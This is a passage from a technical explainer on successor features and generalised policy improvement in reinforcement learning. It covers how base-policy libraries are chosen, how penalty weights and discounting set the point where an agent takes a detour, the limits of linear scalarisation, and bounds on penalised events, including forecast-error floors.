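DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", trains several policies together and rewards them for being easy to tell apart. Alver and Precup adapted it so that policies had to differ in what they picked up, and trained three. Each policy collected either both red and green items or neither. This made them easy to tell apart, but none treated red items differently from green ones.

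A second method repeatedly trains a new policy on the reward function for which the current library does worst. Its results depended on the weight vector it started from, and Alver and Precup list thirteen different libraries it produced. All thirteen contain a policy that avoids both types of item, probably because the worst reward function for a collecting agent penalises both types, and the best policy for that function is to touch neither. Only four of the thirteen also contain both mixed-sign policies. The method's weak average score therefore includes some starting points that produced a good library and more that didn't.

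A third method trains each new policy on weights that oppose the average successor features of the policies already in the library. After the second policy, it added only policies that avoided everything.

Such policies amount to standing still, which Barreto and colleagues had identified as a problem with base tasks that contain only negative rewards. They left open what a good "behavioural basis" would be. Alver and Precup answered that question with a theorem, for worlds that meet its conditions. A training task should contain both an object to seek and an object to avoid, because its policy then has to learn how to get past one object on the way to another.

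One of the 2018 study's additional experiments included a library of this kind. Each base task had a weight of 1 for one object type and −0.1 for the other three, the sign pattern that Alver and Precup later recommended. Barreto and colleagues used it to check that transfer works with base tasks other than the standard four.

### Choosing training tasks for a whole range of weights

Discounting matters in most applications, and features often can't be reached separately. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) describes a way to build a library that doesn't require either of Alver and Precup's simplifications or deterministic dynamics. The method comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards at once. If we treat each feature as a separate objective, a policy's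 successor features are its scores on those objectives.

The aim is a *convex coverage set*, a set of policies that includes at least one optimal policy for each allowed weight vector. Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI over such a set maximises expected discounted return for every allowed weight vector.

Alegre and colleagues allow only weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. They say this loses no generality, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. But rescaling by a positive number doesn't change signs, so it can't turn (1, −1) into an allowed vector. The optimality proof doesn't depend on the signs and would work for a wider set of weights, but the algorithm starts from the corners of the non-negative set and searches inside it.

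A designer can work around this by recording the unwanted event as −1 instead of 1, so that a positive weight on it acts as a penalty. In Deep Sea Treasure, one of the paper's test environments, a submarine searches a grid for treasure, and the second feature is −1 on every step to penalise time spent. If the agent should seek food on some days and avoid it on others, it needs two features for food, one positive and one negative. But the number of weight vectors that the algorithm must examine can grow exponentially with the number of features.

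The small coffee grid shows how the optimistic linear support algorithm chooses its training tasks. The features are coffee and minus-food, with weights $(1-x, x)$. At $x = 0$ only coffee counts, and at $x = 1$ only avoiding food counts.

1. The algorithm first trains a policy at each extreme. For $x = 0$ it gets the straight walk through the food, with successor features of 0.81 for coffee and −0.90 for minus-food. For $x = 1$ it can get a policy that stands still, with zeros for both.
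2. It works out where the better of the two changes. The straight walk is worth $0.81(1-x) - 0.90x$ and standing still is worth 0, so they are equal at $x \approx 0.47$. This is called a corner weight. By a theorem from the 1988 doctoral thesis of H.-T. Cheng, a library's largest shortfall from the optimum always lies at one of its corner weights.
3. It estimates how much it could gain there. The first two policies show that nothing can beat 0.81 for coffee or 0 for minus-food. A policy that had both would be worth about 0.43 at this corner, where the present library offers 0. This is the optimistic part, and when there are several corners the algorithm tries the most promising one first.
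4. It trains a policy at $x \approx 0.47$ and finds the detour round the food, with successor features of 0.656 and 0. Its value there is about 0.35.
5. The detour creates a new corner at $x \approx 0.15$, where it is worth as much as the straight walk. Training there finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

The finished library contains the straight walk, the detour and standing still, and for every value of $x$ one of these is optimal from the starting cell. The algorithm found the detour by training on a task that combined a goal with a penalty. It selected that task at the point where the existing policies were least adequate, so nobody had to specify it in advance.

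In practice, GPI often allows learning to stop early. Deep Sea Treasure has ten treasures and ten optimal trade-offs between treasure and time. Alegre and colleagues' agent could reproduce all ten trade-offs through GPI after learning only three policies, whereas the algorithm needed 13 rounds to learn the complete set policy by policy.

Alegre and colleagues also tested Alver and Precup's independent policies on a 13-by-13 grid of four rooms with three types of object, where the policies did poorly. They suggest that the cause is discounting, which Alver and Precup's theorem leaves out. The layout may also have contributed, because it has a goal cell that triggers all three features at once and ends the episode. On every test task this cell is worth 1, at least as much as any object. A policy trained with weights such as (1, −1, −1) would lose reward by going there, so a library of three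 such policies might contain no route to the goal. The goal cell also means that, strictly speaking, the features aren't separately reachable.

All the test weights were zero or positive, so the agent never had anything to avoid. The poor result is a reason to be cautious about using avoidance-trained policies for pure collecting tasks with discounting, but it is not evidence against their advantage on mixed-sign tasks.

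### Changing the weights along the way

GPI normally uses the task's own weights in every state. The option keyboard, a method by Barreto and co-workers, adds a second policy that chooses GPI's weights based on the current state. Such an agent could penalise food heavily when it is close and less elsewhere. This might seem to make the choice of base policies less important, since the agent can also compensate for their behaviour by changing the weights.

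Alver and Precup tested a version of this in which a second policy learned, by Q-learning, to choose among five weight vectors. They used two tasks that no single weight vector can express. In one, the agent had to collect all items of one type before the other, and in the other it had to collect whichever type was more abundant. Changing weights did not make up for base policies that had never learned to avoid anything. The agent learned faster and ended with a higher reward with the mixed-sign pair of base policies than with the seek-only pair. With the mixed-sign pair, it also matched the final performance of a deep Q-learning agent trained directly on each task.

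*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* presents an algorithm for choosing base policies specifically for this kind of agent. The algorithm picks each new base policy to help the weight-choosing policy better approximate a convex coverage set. The paper reports that this method needs significantly fewer base policies than earlier methods to reach optimal behaviour on new tasks without further learning. It also reports better results than GPI-based methods in high-dimensional problems, by a margin that grows with the number of features. The combined agent can also solve some tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features, which a convex coverage set alone can't do.

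In practice, avoidance would need fewer base policies, but part of the skill would move into the policy that chooses the weights, which also has to be learned beforehand. As with optimistic linear support, optimality is guaranteed for penalties only if the coverage set was built for a range of weights that includes negative ones.

Other recent methods do without a hand-picked library. Di Ventura and colleagues describe a family of methods that train on many random reward functions, on the assumption that a diverse enough sample will cover whatever task comes later. One of these, functional reward encoding, draws its training rewards from a mixture of goal-reaching tasks, linear functions and random neural networks. They note that generalisation depends critically on what this mixture covers. If the grid results carry over to these methods, the mixture should include many rewards that combine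 a goal with a penalty.

### What total reward leaves out

The main results in these experiments are all measures of reward. Barreto and colleagues plot the average reward per episode, Alver and Precup a normalised sum of rewards, and Alegre and colleagues the expected discounted return. On a mixed-sign task, each measure combines the gains from the goal with the losses from the penalised event, so it doesn't show the two separately.

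Suppose the weights are (1, −1). One agent collects 10 coffees and 3 items of food, and another collects 7 coffees and no food. Both score 7. If the designer is willing to accept one item of food for each extra coffee, the agents are equally good and the score is the right measure. If the designer chose the negative weight because food should be left alone, the second agent is much better, but the score doesn't reflect the difference. An agent could also improve its score over time while collecting more food, if its coffee count rose faster.

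The same problem affects comparisons between libraries. The mixed-sign pair must earn its higher reward by collecting more wanted items, fewer unwanted ones, or both. Its near-zero forecasts for the unwanted items make it likely that it collects fewer of them, but the reward alone doesn't establish this.

Tasks without any goal are an exception. Some of the test tasks in the 2018 study had only negative weights, and at the two ends of the 2020 study's range of tasks, the agent essentially had to avoid one type of object and ignore the other. The reward on such a task is minus the weighted count of penalised pickups. But an agent has no reason to go near the objects on these tasks, so the one that got stuck in the corner of the hand-worked grid would have earned a perfect score. Avoidance is harder when the wanted objects lie among the unwanted ones, and on those tasks the total reward combines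 penalties with gains, so the count of penalised pickups can't be read from it.

The 2018 scores are also hard to interpret because Barreto and colleagues measured their agents while these were still exploring, with at least one decision in twenty made at random. Some of the penalised pickups would have come from random moves, and an average can't separate them from pickups the agent chose under GPI because the expected reward outweighed the penalty. Averages also hide how the pickups were distributed across episodes. An agent that touches one unwanted object in every episode has the same mean as one that touches ten in every tenth episode and none in the others.

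Two of the studies come closer to reporting each feature separately. Alver and Precup show the successor features' forecast for each type of item, but only for one state and one action. For Deep Sea Treasure, Alegre and colleagues plot each policy as a point, with treasure on one axis and the time penalty on the other. A chart of coffee against food would require no new measurements, because the features already record every pickup.

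## How is the penalty traded against the goals?

Total reward is a weighted sum of coffee and food, so the designer sets the exchange rate between them by choosing the weights. For the task $w = (g, -\lambda)$ the rate is $\lambda/g$, meaning the agent will give up to $\lambda/g$ units of discounted coffee to avoid one discounted item of food. At the same rate, an agent can be cautious in one place and careless in another, because its choice also depends on the length of the detour and how much coffee lies behind the food.

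### Only the ratio counts

If a designer multiplies both weights by the same positive number, every value $\psi \cdot w$ scales by that factor. The order of the values stays the same, so GPI takes the same action in every state. The weights (1, −0.5), (10, −5) and (0.02, −0.01) therefore all describe the same task. Tasks with two features differ only in the direction of $w$, so Barreto and colleagues could arrange their coffee-and-food tasks along a single line.

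How cautious a penalty of 100 makes the agent therefore depends on the goal weight, and a designer can easily weaken a penalty by accident. Suppose a designer thinks the agent is too slow to fetch coffee and raises the goal weight from 1 to 4, but leaves the penalty at 0.5. In the small grid, the straight walk through the food used to be worth $0.81 - 0.45 = 0.36$, and the five-step detour 0.656. Now the straight walk is worth $3.24 - 0.45 = 2.79$ and the detour 2.62, so the agent walks through the food. The same change would weaken every penalty in a task with several penalised features. It would have no effect on behaviour if the goal were the only feature, because it would only rescale the values.

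### The penalty at which a detour pays

Suppose a direct route reaches the goal on step $n$ and triggers the penalised event on step $k$. A detour reaches the same goal on step $m$ and avoids the event. Nothing else happens on either route. Their values are

$$\text{direct: } g\gamma^{n-1} - \lambda\gamma^{k-1} \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } g\gamma^{m-1}$$

The two are equal at the *switching penalty*

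$$\lambda^* = \frac{g\left(\gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^{m-1}\right)}{\gamma^{k-1}}$$

The agent takes the direct route below $\lambda^*$ and the detour above it. The numerator is the reward lost to the delay, and the denominator is the discounted count of the event. If there is no detour, the agent's alternative is to stay away from the goal and collect nothing, so the term with $m$ disappears.

For the direct route in the small grid, $n = 3$ and $k = 2$:

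| Alternative to the direct route | $\lambda^*$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\lambda^*$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step detour | 0.17g | 0.02g |
| Twenty-step detour | 0.75g | 0.16g |
| No detour | 0.90g | 0.99g |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of $0.5g$ makes the agent take a five-step detour but not a twenty-step one. In the last row, where there is no detour, the agent gives up the coffee if the penalty is above $0.9g$. It never does so when a detour exists, because the detour has positive value however large the penalty is.

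The second column shows that the discount factor matters as much as the penalty. If a designer raises $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead, delay reduces the goal's discounted value much less. A penalty of $0.2g$, which justified only the short detour before, then justifies the long one too.

Dividing through by $\gamma^{k-1}$ gives $\lambda^* = g(\gamma^{n-k} - \gamma^{m-k})$, which depends only on the gaps between the events. Adding ten steps to the start of both routes therefore doesn't change the threshold. But if the harm comes long after the goal, the threshold rises steeply. Suppose the agent gets its coffee on step 3, the harm follows on step 23, and the only way to prevent it is to go without coffee. The threshold is then $0.9^{-20}g$, or about $8.2g$. If the penalty is smaller than that, the agent takes the coffee and the harm follows.

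Uncertain harm has a similar effect. If the direct route triggers the event only one time in ten, its penalised count falls to a tenth and the switching penalty becomes ten times as large, $1.7g$ for the five-step detour and $9g$ without a detour. For any two policies, the general rule is

$$\lambda^* = g \times \frac{\text{difference in goal count}}{\text{difference in penalised count}}$$

Many tasks also include a small penalty for every step, to discourage dawdling. In the small grid, a step penalty of $0.1g$ lowers the return from the detour, so the food penalty at which the agent switches to it rises from $0.17g$ to about $0.32g$. A designer who penalises both food and lost time therefore gets an agent that is readier to walk through food. The step penalty also lowers the return from standing still for ever, so without a detour the agent gives up only when the food penalty exceeds $1.7g$,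 instead of $0.9g$.

These thresholds all assume that some base policy would complete the detour. The vertical-first coffee-seeker would not, so with that policy the agent goes through the food at any penalty between $0.17g$ and $0.9g$, even though a worthwhile detour exists.

### Several goals behind one hazard

Suppose the food blocks a corridor that has three cups of coffee behind it, which the agent would reach on steps 3, 4 and 5. The goal count is now $0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 \approx 2.2$, while the penalised count is still 0.9, because the agent has to cross the food only once. The agent gives up the coffee only if the penalty exceeds about $2.4g$. If a detour delays every cup by two steps, the penalty above which the agent takes it rises in the same proportion as the goal count, from $0.17g$ with one cup to $0.46g$ with three. With no detour and a cup on every step from the third onwards,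 for ever, the agent crosses the food at any penalty below $9g$.

A penalty equal to $g$ thus makes the agent refuse to cross when one cup is behind the food and cross when three are. The agent weighs food against coffee in the same way both times, but a designer who tested it only with single cups might conclude that it never touches food. The threshold depends on how much coffee each item of food gives access to. If each of the three cups has its own item of food directly in front of it, the threshold is $0.9g$ again. A penalty meant to prevent crossing everywhere has to outweigh the largest total reward behind any item of food in the environment, which is the starting point for the results on very large penalties discussed later.

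### A compromise that no penalty selects

So far, a designer who wants more caution can raise the penalty and get it. But some levels of caution are out of reach at any penalty. Suppose the agent must commit itself at the start to one of three policies:

| Policy | Goal count | Penalised count |
|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, bold | 1 | 1 |
| C, in between | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With $g = 1$, policy A is worth 0.5, B is worth $1 - \lambda$ and C is worth $0.7 - 0.5\lambda$. As the penalty rises, the values change as follows:

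| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.5** | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | **0.5** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The choice switches from B to A at $\lambda = 0.5$. C is never chosen, because it beats A only at penalties below 0.4 and B only at penalties above 0.6. A designer who raises the penalty in small steps therefore sees no change up to 0.5, where the penalised events disappear and the goal count falls by half.

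C is never the best policy because the goal count rises more between C and B than between A and C, for the same increase in penalised events. Moving from A to C adds half a penalised event and 0.2 to the goal count, while moving from C to B adds another half event and 0.3 to the goal count. With a fixed penalty per event, whenever the first move improves the total return, the second improves it by more. If C had a goal count of 0.8 instead, the first move would add more goals than the second, and C would be the best policy at every penalty between 0.4 and 0.6.

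Better base policies don't remove the jump. An agent that is optimal for its weights follows the policy with the highest weighted sum, and if these three policies are the only possible ones, that policy is always A or B. So a convex coverage set, the kind of library that Alegre and colleagues build, doesn't need to include C.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have long known about this limit. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that scalarisation, which collapses several objectives into one number, is fundamentally limited as a way to find *Pareto-optimal* policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*,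 Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site is poorer overall, there may be no pair of prices for the two minerals that gives it the highest total value.

An experiment shows how much a designer can lose this way. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a version of the submarine game Deep Sea Treasure in which the deeper treasures are disproportionately valuable. It has ten Pareto-optimal solutions. They trained an agent on each of 11 weightings, spaced evenly from all treasure to all time, and ended up with only two of the ten. These were the two extremes, with discounted treasure of 1 for a time cost of 1, and 18.61 for a time cost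 of 8.64. Another solution offers 13.71 for a time cost of 8.33. An agent prepared to pay that much time for 13.71 would gladly pay 0.31 more for a further 4.9 of treasure, so it carries on to the end. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs in memory instead of a single weighted value, found nine of the ten. (In Alegre and colleagues' version of the game, linear weights reach all ten trade-offs, so the difficulty depends on the environment.)

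### Tossing a coin between caution and boldness

The limit changes if the agent may choose between policies at random. An agent that follows A half the time and B half the time has an expected goal count of 0.75 and an expected penalised count of 0.5. C has a lower goal count and the same penalised count, so it is no longer Pareto-optimal.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds in general. If policies may choose actions at random in each state, the achievable combinations of objectives form a convex set, one without dents, and every Pareto-optimal combination is optimal for some weights. They presented this as correcting a belief held for more than a decade. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that if policies are deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, some Pareto-optimal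 policies may not be optimal for any weights.

Later papers cite only the half that supports their argument. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) says linear weighting cannot find solutions in concave regions, where C lies, while *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the convexity result in favour of linear weights. The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of policy. GPI takes the action with the highest value, so a GPI agent is deterministic except when actions tie, and the older limit applies to it.

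Randomising would help a designer less than the theorem suggests. At $\lambda = 0.5$, A, B and every mixture of them have the same value of 0.5, so the weights don't determine which mixture the agent follows. The agent is bold at 0.49 and cautious at 0.51. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy, and that the slightest error in setting the others does too. They add a term to the reward that favours some randomness in the agent's actions, so that the best mixture changes gradually with the weights. But random behaviour is not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues say it may be unethical when treating patients.

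A different formula can select C without randomness. *Chebyshev scalarisation* starts from an ideal point, here a goal count of 1 with no penalised events, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. With a weight of 0.6 on the goal and 0.4 on the penalised event, the largest shortfall is 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. In practice, Shah and Jeewa's Chebyshev agent found only three of the ten solutions in Deep Sea Treasure, and on the four-room grid from the successor-feature literature it found fewer than linear weighting did. A largest shortfall is also not a sum of rewards over steps, so an agent with successor features can't calculate it in each state from its forecasts alone and would also have to remember what it had already collected.

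An agent could also change the weights during the task. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that constant preferences become a problem in tasks that call for approach at some times and avoidance at others. The option keyboard changes the weights to handle such tasks. If C consists of crossing one hazard and going round the next, an agent could reproduce it with a low penalty at the first hazard and a high one at the second.

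### When a finite price is the right tool

For many harms, the designer wants a rate of exchange between the harm and the goals. Roijers and colleagues mention a self-driving vehicle that should keep down both travel time and fuel costs. If it avoided burning fuel entirely, it could not drive anywhere. Some noise, wear or delay is likewise acceptable for a good reason, though larger amounts need a better one. In such cases the feature can record an amount, such as litres of fuel, so that doubling the harm doubles the penalty. If large amounts are disproportionately bad, the designer can add a second feature that records only the excess over some level.

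Sometimes a market price sets the penalty. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance passengers' time against pollution, for which it buys credits at a constantly changing price. Computing a new plan for each day's price may be infeasible, so they suggest preparing a set of policies in advance and selecting one when the price is known. An agent with successor features can do this by putting the day's price into the weight vector.

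A finite penalty also lets the agent choose when every option carries some risk. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a goal count of 0.81 and a penalised count of 0.02 for collisions, or a longer one with counts of 0.656 and 0.005. Standing still has a penalised count of 0.002, because someone may walk into the robot. By the general rule, the robot takes the short route at penalties up to about $10g$, the longer one from there to about $219g$, and stands still above that. Roijers and colleagues contrast ordinary objectives with constraints, where any policy that meets the constraint ranks above any that doesn't, however well the second does otherwise. If the constraint is that the collision count be zero, all three options fail it, and the constraint doesn't rank a count of 0.005 above one of 0.02.

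Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Some researchers hold that a suitable value can always be found. Roijers and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. They reply that even where this is possible in principle, it may force people to state their preferences in an unnatural way. If a new railway line would spoil a beautiful view, one could estimate the loss from the fall in local house prices, but a planning committee may find it much easier to choose between actual plans than to agree on a figure. Successor features also allow this kind of choice, because the designer can list the goal count and penalised count of each known policy and pick a pair without setting a weight. The list could include C, but if the designer chose it, the agent would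 have to follow C directly, since no fixed penalty would lead GPI to it.

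## What does GPI guarantee about the penalised event?

The GPI theorem guarantees a minimum total value, which is the reward from goals minus the penalties. An agent can therefore trigger the penalised event more often than any of its base policies would and still satisfy the theorem. If one of the base policies is harmless and the penalty is large, the theorem also implies a cap on the number of penalised events, but prediction errors limit how low that cap can be.

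### The theorem and its proof

An agent's successor features are normally estimates, so Barreto and colleagues state the theorem for approximate values. Suppose each estimate $\tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, for every base policy, state and action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Then for every state and first action

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \geq \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

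With exact values, $\epsilon$ is 0 and this is the inequality given earlier.

The proof is easiest to follow in the exact case. Write $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ for the highest value that any base policy has for action $a$ in state $s$. Now compare agents that commit to a single base policy later and later:

1. The first agent takes action $a$ and then commits to the best base policy. Its expected total is $Q_{\max}(s,a)$.
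2. The second agent takes $a$, makes one GPI choice in the next state, and only then commits. The GPI choice is the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$ in that state. The first agent's base policy would also have picked some action there, and no action has a higher $Q_{\max}$ than the GPI choice. The second agent therefore does at least as well as the first.
3. By the same reasoning, two GPI choices before committing are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on.
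4. As the commitment moves further into the future, discounting shrinks its effect towards zero. In the limit the agent follows GPI for ever, and its total is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is therefore at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$.

In symbols, the second step is

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\right] \geq r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The reward $r$ appears on both sides, so its sign makes no difference. The rest of the argument relies only on the facts that a maximum is at least as large as every value it is taken over and that $\gamma$ is below 1. The theorem therefore holds for penalties as it does for rewards.

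With estimated values, each postponement can lose up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. The discounted sum of these losses leaves the agent at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the highest *estimated* value. That estimate may be $\epsilon$ too low, which brings the maximum loss to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Barreto and colleagues point out that ordinary policy improvement, with a single policy, has the same maximum loss.

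The inequality fixes the first action, but the same bound holds if each policy chooses its own. GPI's first action has an estimate at least as high as the base policy's, so the comparison with the highest estimate still works and the loss is still at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This version compares the expected returns of the agent and a base policy from the same state.

### A higher total with twice the harm

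Suppose an agent passes through two rooms in sequence. In each room it can either skip or grab one goal, which also triggers one penalised event. Base policy 1 grabs only in the first room and base policy 2 only in the second. The weights are $w = (1, -0.5)$, so each grab is worth 0.5. The example omits discounting because it has only two steps.

In the first room the agent compares four forecasts:

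| First action | Then follow policy 1 | Then follow policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grab | 0.5 | **1** |
| Skip | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent grabs now because grabbing and then following policy 2, which would grab again, has the highest value. In the second room, grabbing is worth 0.5 and skipping is worth 0, so it grabs there too.

| Policy | Goals | Penalised events | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
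| Base policy 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| GPI policy | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The value has doubled, as the theorem allows, and the number of penalised events has doubled too. With a hundred rooms and a hundred base policies that each grab in a different room, the GPI policy would grab in every room and trigger a hundred penalised events, while each base policy triggers one. So no fixed multiple of the base policies' counts limits the GPI policy's count in general.

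GPI can trigger the penalised event even if none of the base policies do. If both base policies are replaced with a single policy that always skips, the agent still values "grab now, then skip" at 0.5 and skipping at 0, so it grabs in both rooms. A designer who tested that base policy on its own would never see a penalised event, and would learn nothing about how GPI behaves when it uses that policy.

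GPI is working correctly here. Grabbing in both rooms is the best possible behaviour at these weights, because the designer set the penalty for the event at half the value of a goal. The guarantee that GPI's policy is at least as good as every base policy does not mean that it is at least as safe.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its goals either. In the small grid, for example, the agent stalled in the corner. Alver and Precup complain that the guarantee "does not say much", because it doesn't specify how large the improvement will be or how to choose the base policies. For avoidance, it also doesn't specify which feature the improvement will come from.

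Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* that naive use of GPI does not guarantee that the resulting policy meets an explicit safety requirement. Their method applies GPI to the reward plus a multiplier times a safety score, and they extend the theory to cover it. But their bound is still on this combined total, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent meets the requirement.

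They also counted failures separately from reward, which few experiments with successor features do. In a four-room grid with traps, they compared fixed multipliers of 0, which ignores the safety cost, and 1, which adds it to the reward unscaled, with a multiplier that the agent re-estimated as it went along. The re-estimated multiplier led to fewer failures than either fixed value. Adding a cost to the reward at an arbitrary weight can therefore leave avoidable failures, though 1 may just have been too small a penalty for that grid.

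### A cap that follows from the theorem

Barreto and colleagues do not state a limit on the penalised count, but one follows from their theorem in a few lines. Let $G$ and $H$ be the GPI policy's goal count and penalised count from some state, and let $G_b$ and $H_b$ be those of any one base policy from the same state. With exact forecasts, the theorem gives

$$gG - \lambda H \geq gG_b - \lambda H_b$$

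Moving the penalised counts to one side gives

$$\lambda H \leq \lambda H_b + g(G - G_b)$$

The agent can therefore trigger extra events only if it gains enough extra goals to pay for them. Let $G_{\max}$ be the highest goal count that any policy could achieve from this state. Since $G$ can't exceed it, dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$H \leq H_b + \frac{g\,(G_{\max} - G_b)}{\lambda}$$

This holds for every base policy, so the one that gives the lowest figure sets the cap.

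Suppose one base policy stands still and never triggers the event, so $G_b$ and $H_b$ are both zero. Take $g = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. Even an agent that reached a goal on every step for ever would have a goal count of only $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so $G_{\max}$ is at most 20. With a penalty of 1,000, the cap is

$$H \leq 0 + \frac{20}{1000} = 0.02$$

(This is an expected discounted count, and it is not the same as the chance that the event ever happens.)

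The figure of 20 is pessimistic for most environments. In the small grid, where the episode ends with the first coffee, no policy can get more than 0.81 from the starting cell at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the cap at the same penalty is 0.00081.

Standing still makes the low cap possible here, although it was no use to the coffee-seeking agent earlier because it collects nothing. With only the two original base policies in the two-room example, the cap is $1 + 1/\lambda$, which never falls below 1, even though the agent skips both rooms at any penalty above 1. If the library also contains a policy that always skips, the cap is $2/\lambda$, which is 0.2 at a penalty of 10.

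Standing still isn't always harmless. The delivery robot from the previous section had a collision count of 0.002 even while stationary, and with that base policy the cap in the example above would be 0.022. Other penalties also raise the cap. If each step carries a further penalty of 0.1, standing still for ever loses $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ units of value, and the agent can accept some penalised events to avoid that loss, so the cap rises from $20/1000$ to $22/1000$.

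In two cases the GPI policy can't trigger more events than a base policy, whatever the size of the penalty. The first is a task without goals. With $g = 0$ the total is just $-\lambda H$, so the theorem applies directly to the penalised count, and the agent triggers no more events than the base policy that triggers the fewest. The second is a library that contains a policy with the highest possible goal count, such as a coffee-seeker trained to optimality. Then $G_b = G_{\max}$ and the cap is $H_b$. The agent can't collect more coffee than that coffee-seeker, so under any penalty on food it can't pick up more food either. Neither base policy in the two-room example had the highest possible goal count, which is why the number of events could rise.

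Adding a base policy can make the agent perform worse. Barreto and colleagues say that GPI over a library performs at least as well as GPI over any part of it, but this is true only of the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the only base policy has a value of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. On the left, that policy would take the smaller of two prizes, but the GPI agent would recalculate on arrival and take the larger one, worth 10. Now add a policy that would also ignore the larger prize but has a value of 2 for going right. The agent goes right and gets 2 instead of 10. Adding a policy that stands still can only lower the cap on penalised events, but the designer would need to check separately that the agent still pursues its goals.

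### A floor that no penalty removes

With exact forecasts, a designer can bring the cap as close to the base policy's count as they like by raising the penalty. Forecast errors prevent this. Suppose each entry of $\psi$ is wrong by at most $e$, whatever the cause. To get a value, the agent multiplies the goal entry by $g$ and the penalised entry by $\lambda$, so the value can be wrong by as much as

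$$\epsilon = (g + \lambda)\,e$$

Putting this into the theorem and dividing by $\lambda$ as before gives

$$H \leq H_b + \frac{g\,(G_{\max} - G_b)}{\lambda} + \frac{2\,(1 + g/\lambda)\,e}{1-\gamma}$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the middle term goes to zero, but the last term goes to $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this floor is 0.4. For a library with a harmless policy that stands still, and with $g = 1$ and $G_{\max} = 20$, the cap changes as follows:

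| Penalty | Exact forecasts | Added by errors | Cap on $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 20.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.44 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.404 | 0.604 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.4004 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.40004 | 0.402 |

The cap in the first row restricts nothing, since an event on every step would give a count of only 20. Raising the penalty to about 100 lowers the cap considerably. Raising it further makes little difference, and the designer would do better to improve the forecasts.

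A larger penalty doesn't help because it also multiplies any error in the predicted count of penalised events. At a penalty of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in that count changes the estimated value by 10, which is half the most the agent could gain from goals.

A small example shows that an agent can reach the floor. Suppose that on every step the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, which has a 2% chance of triggering the event and a tiny chance of reaching a goal. The only base policy always plays safe, so the true penalised counts are 0 for the safe action and 0.02 for the risky one. If each forecast is off by 0.01, the agent can forecast 0.01 for both. The penalty then subtracts the same amount from both values, and the agent takes the risky action for its tiny chance of a goal. It does so on every step, so its true penalised count is $0.02/(1-0.95) = 0.4$, however large the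 penalty.

The figure of 0.4 is a worst case, because the agent's errors are unlikely to line up like this in every state. But only the errors on the actions it chooses matter, and GPI tends to choose actions whose forecasts are too favourable because it takes the maximum over estimated values.

Lowering the floor to 0.02 would require $e = 0.0005$. The count can be as high as 20, so this is an accuracy of one part in 40,000, which is hard for a neural network to achieve. Planning further ahead makes the requirement stricter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the original error of 0.01 gives a floor of 2.

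Related bounds depend on the weights in the same way. Feng and colleagues derive a bound with an error term of $\epsilon(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on safety. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) use an error term equal to the forecast error times the length of the weight vector. When the penalty is large, that length is almost equal to the size of the penalty. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that error in the successor features also controls the shortfall of a zero-shot policy that doesn't combine a library, so the problem isn't confined to GPI.

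### How far the agent may be from the best policy

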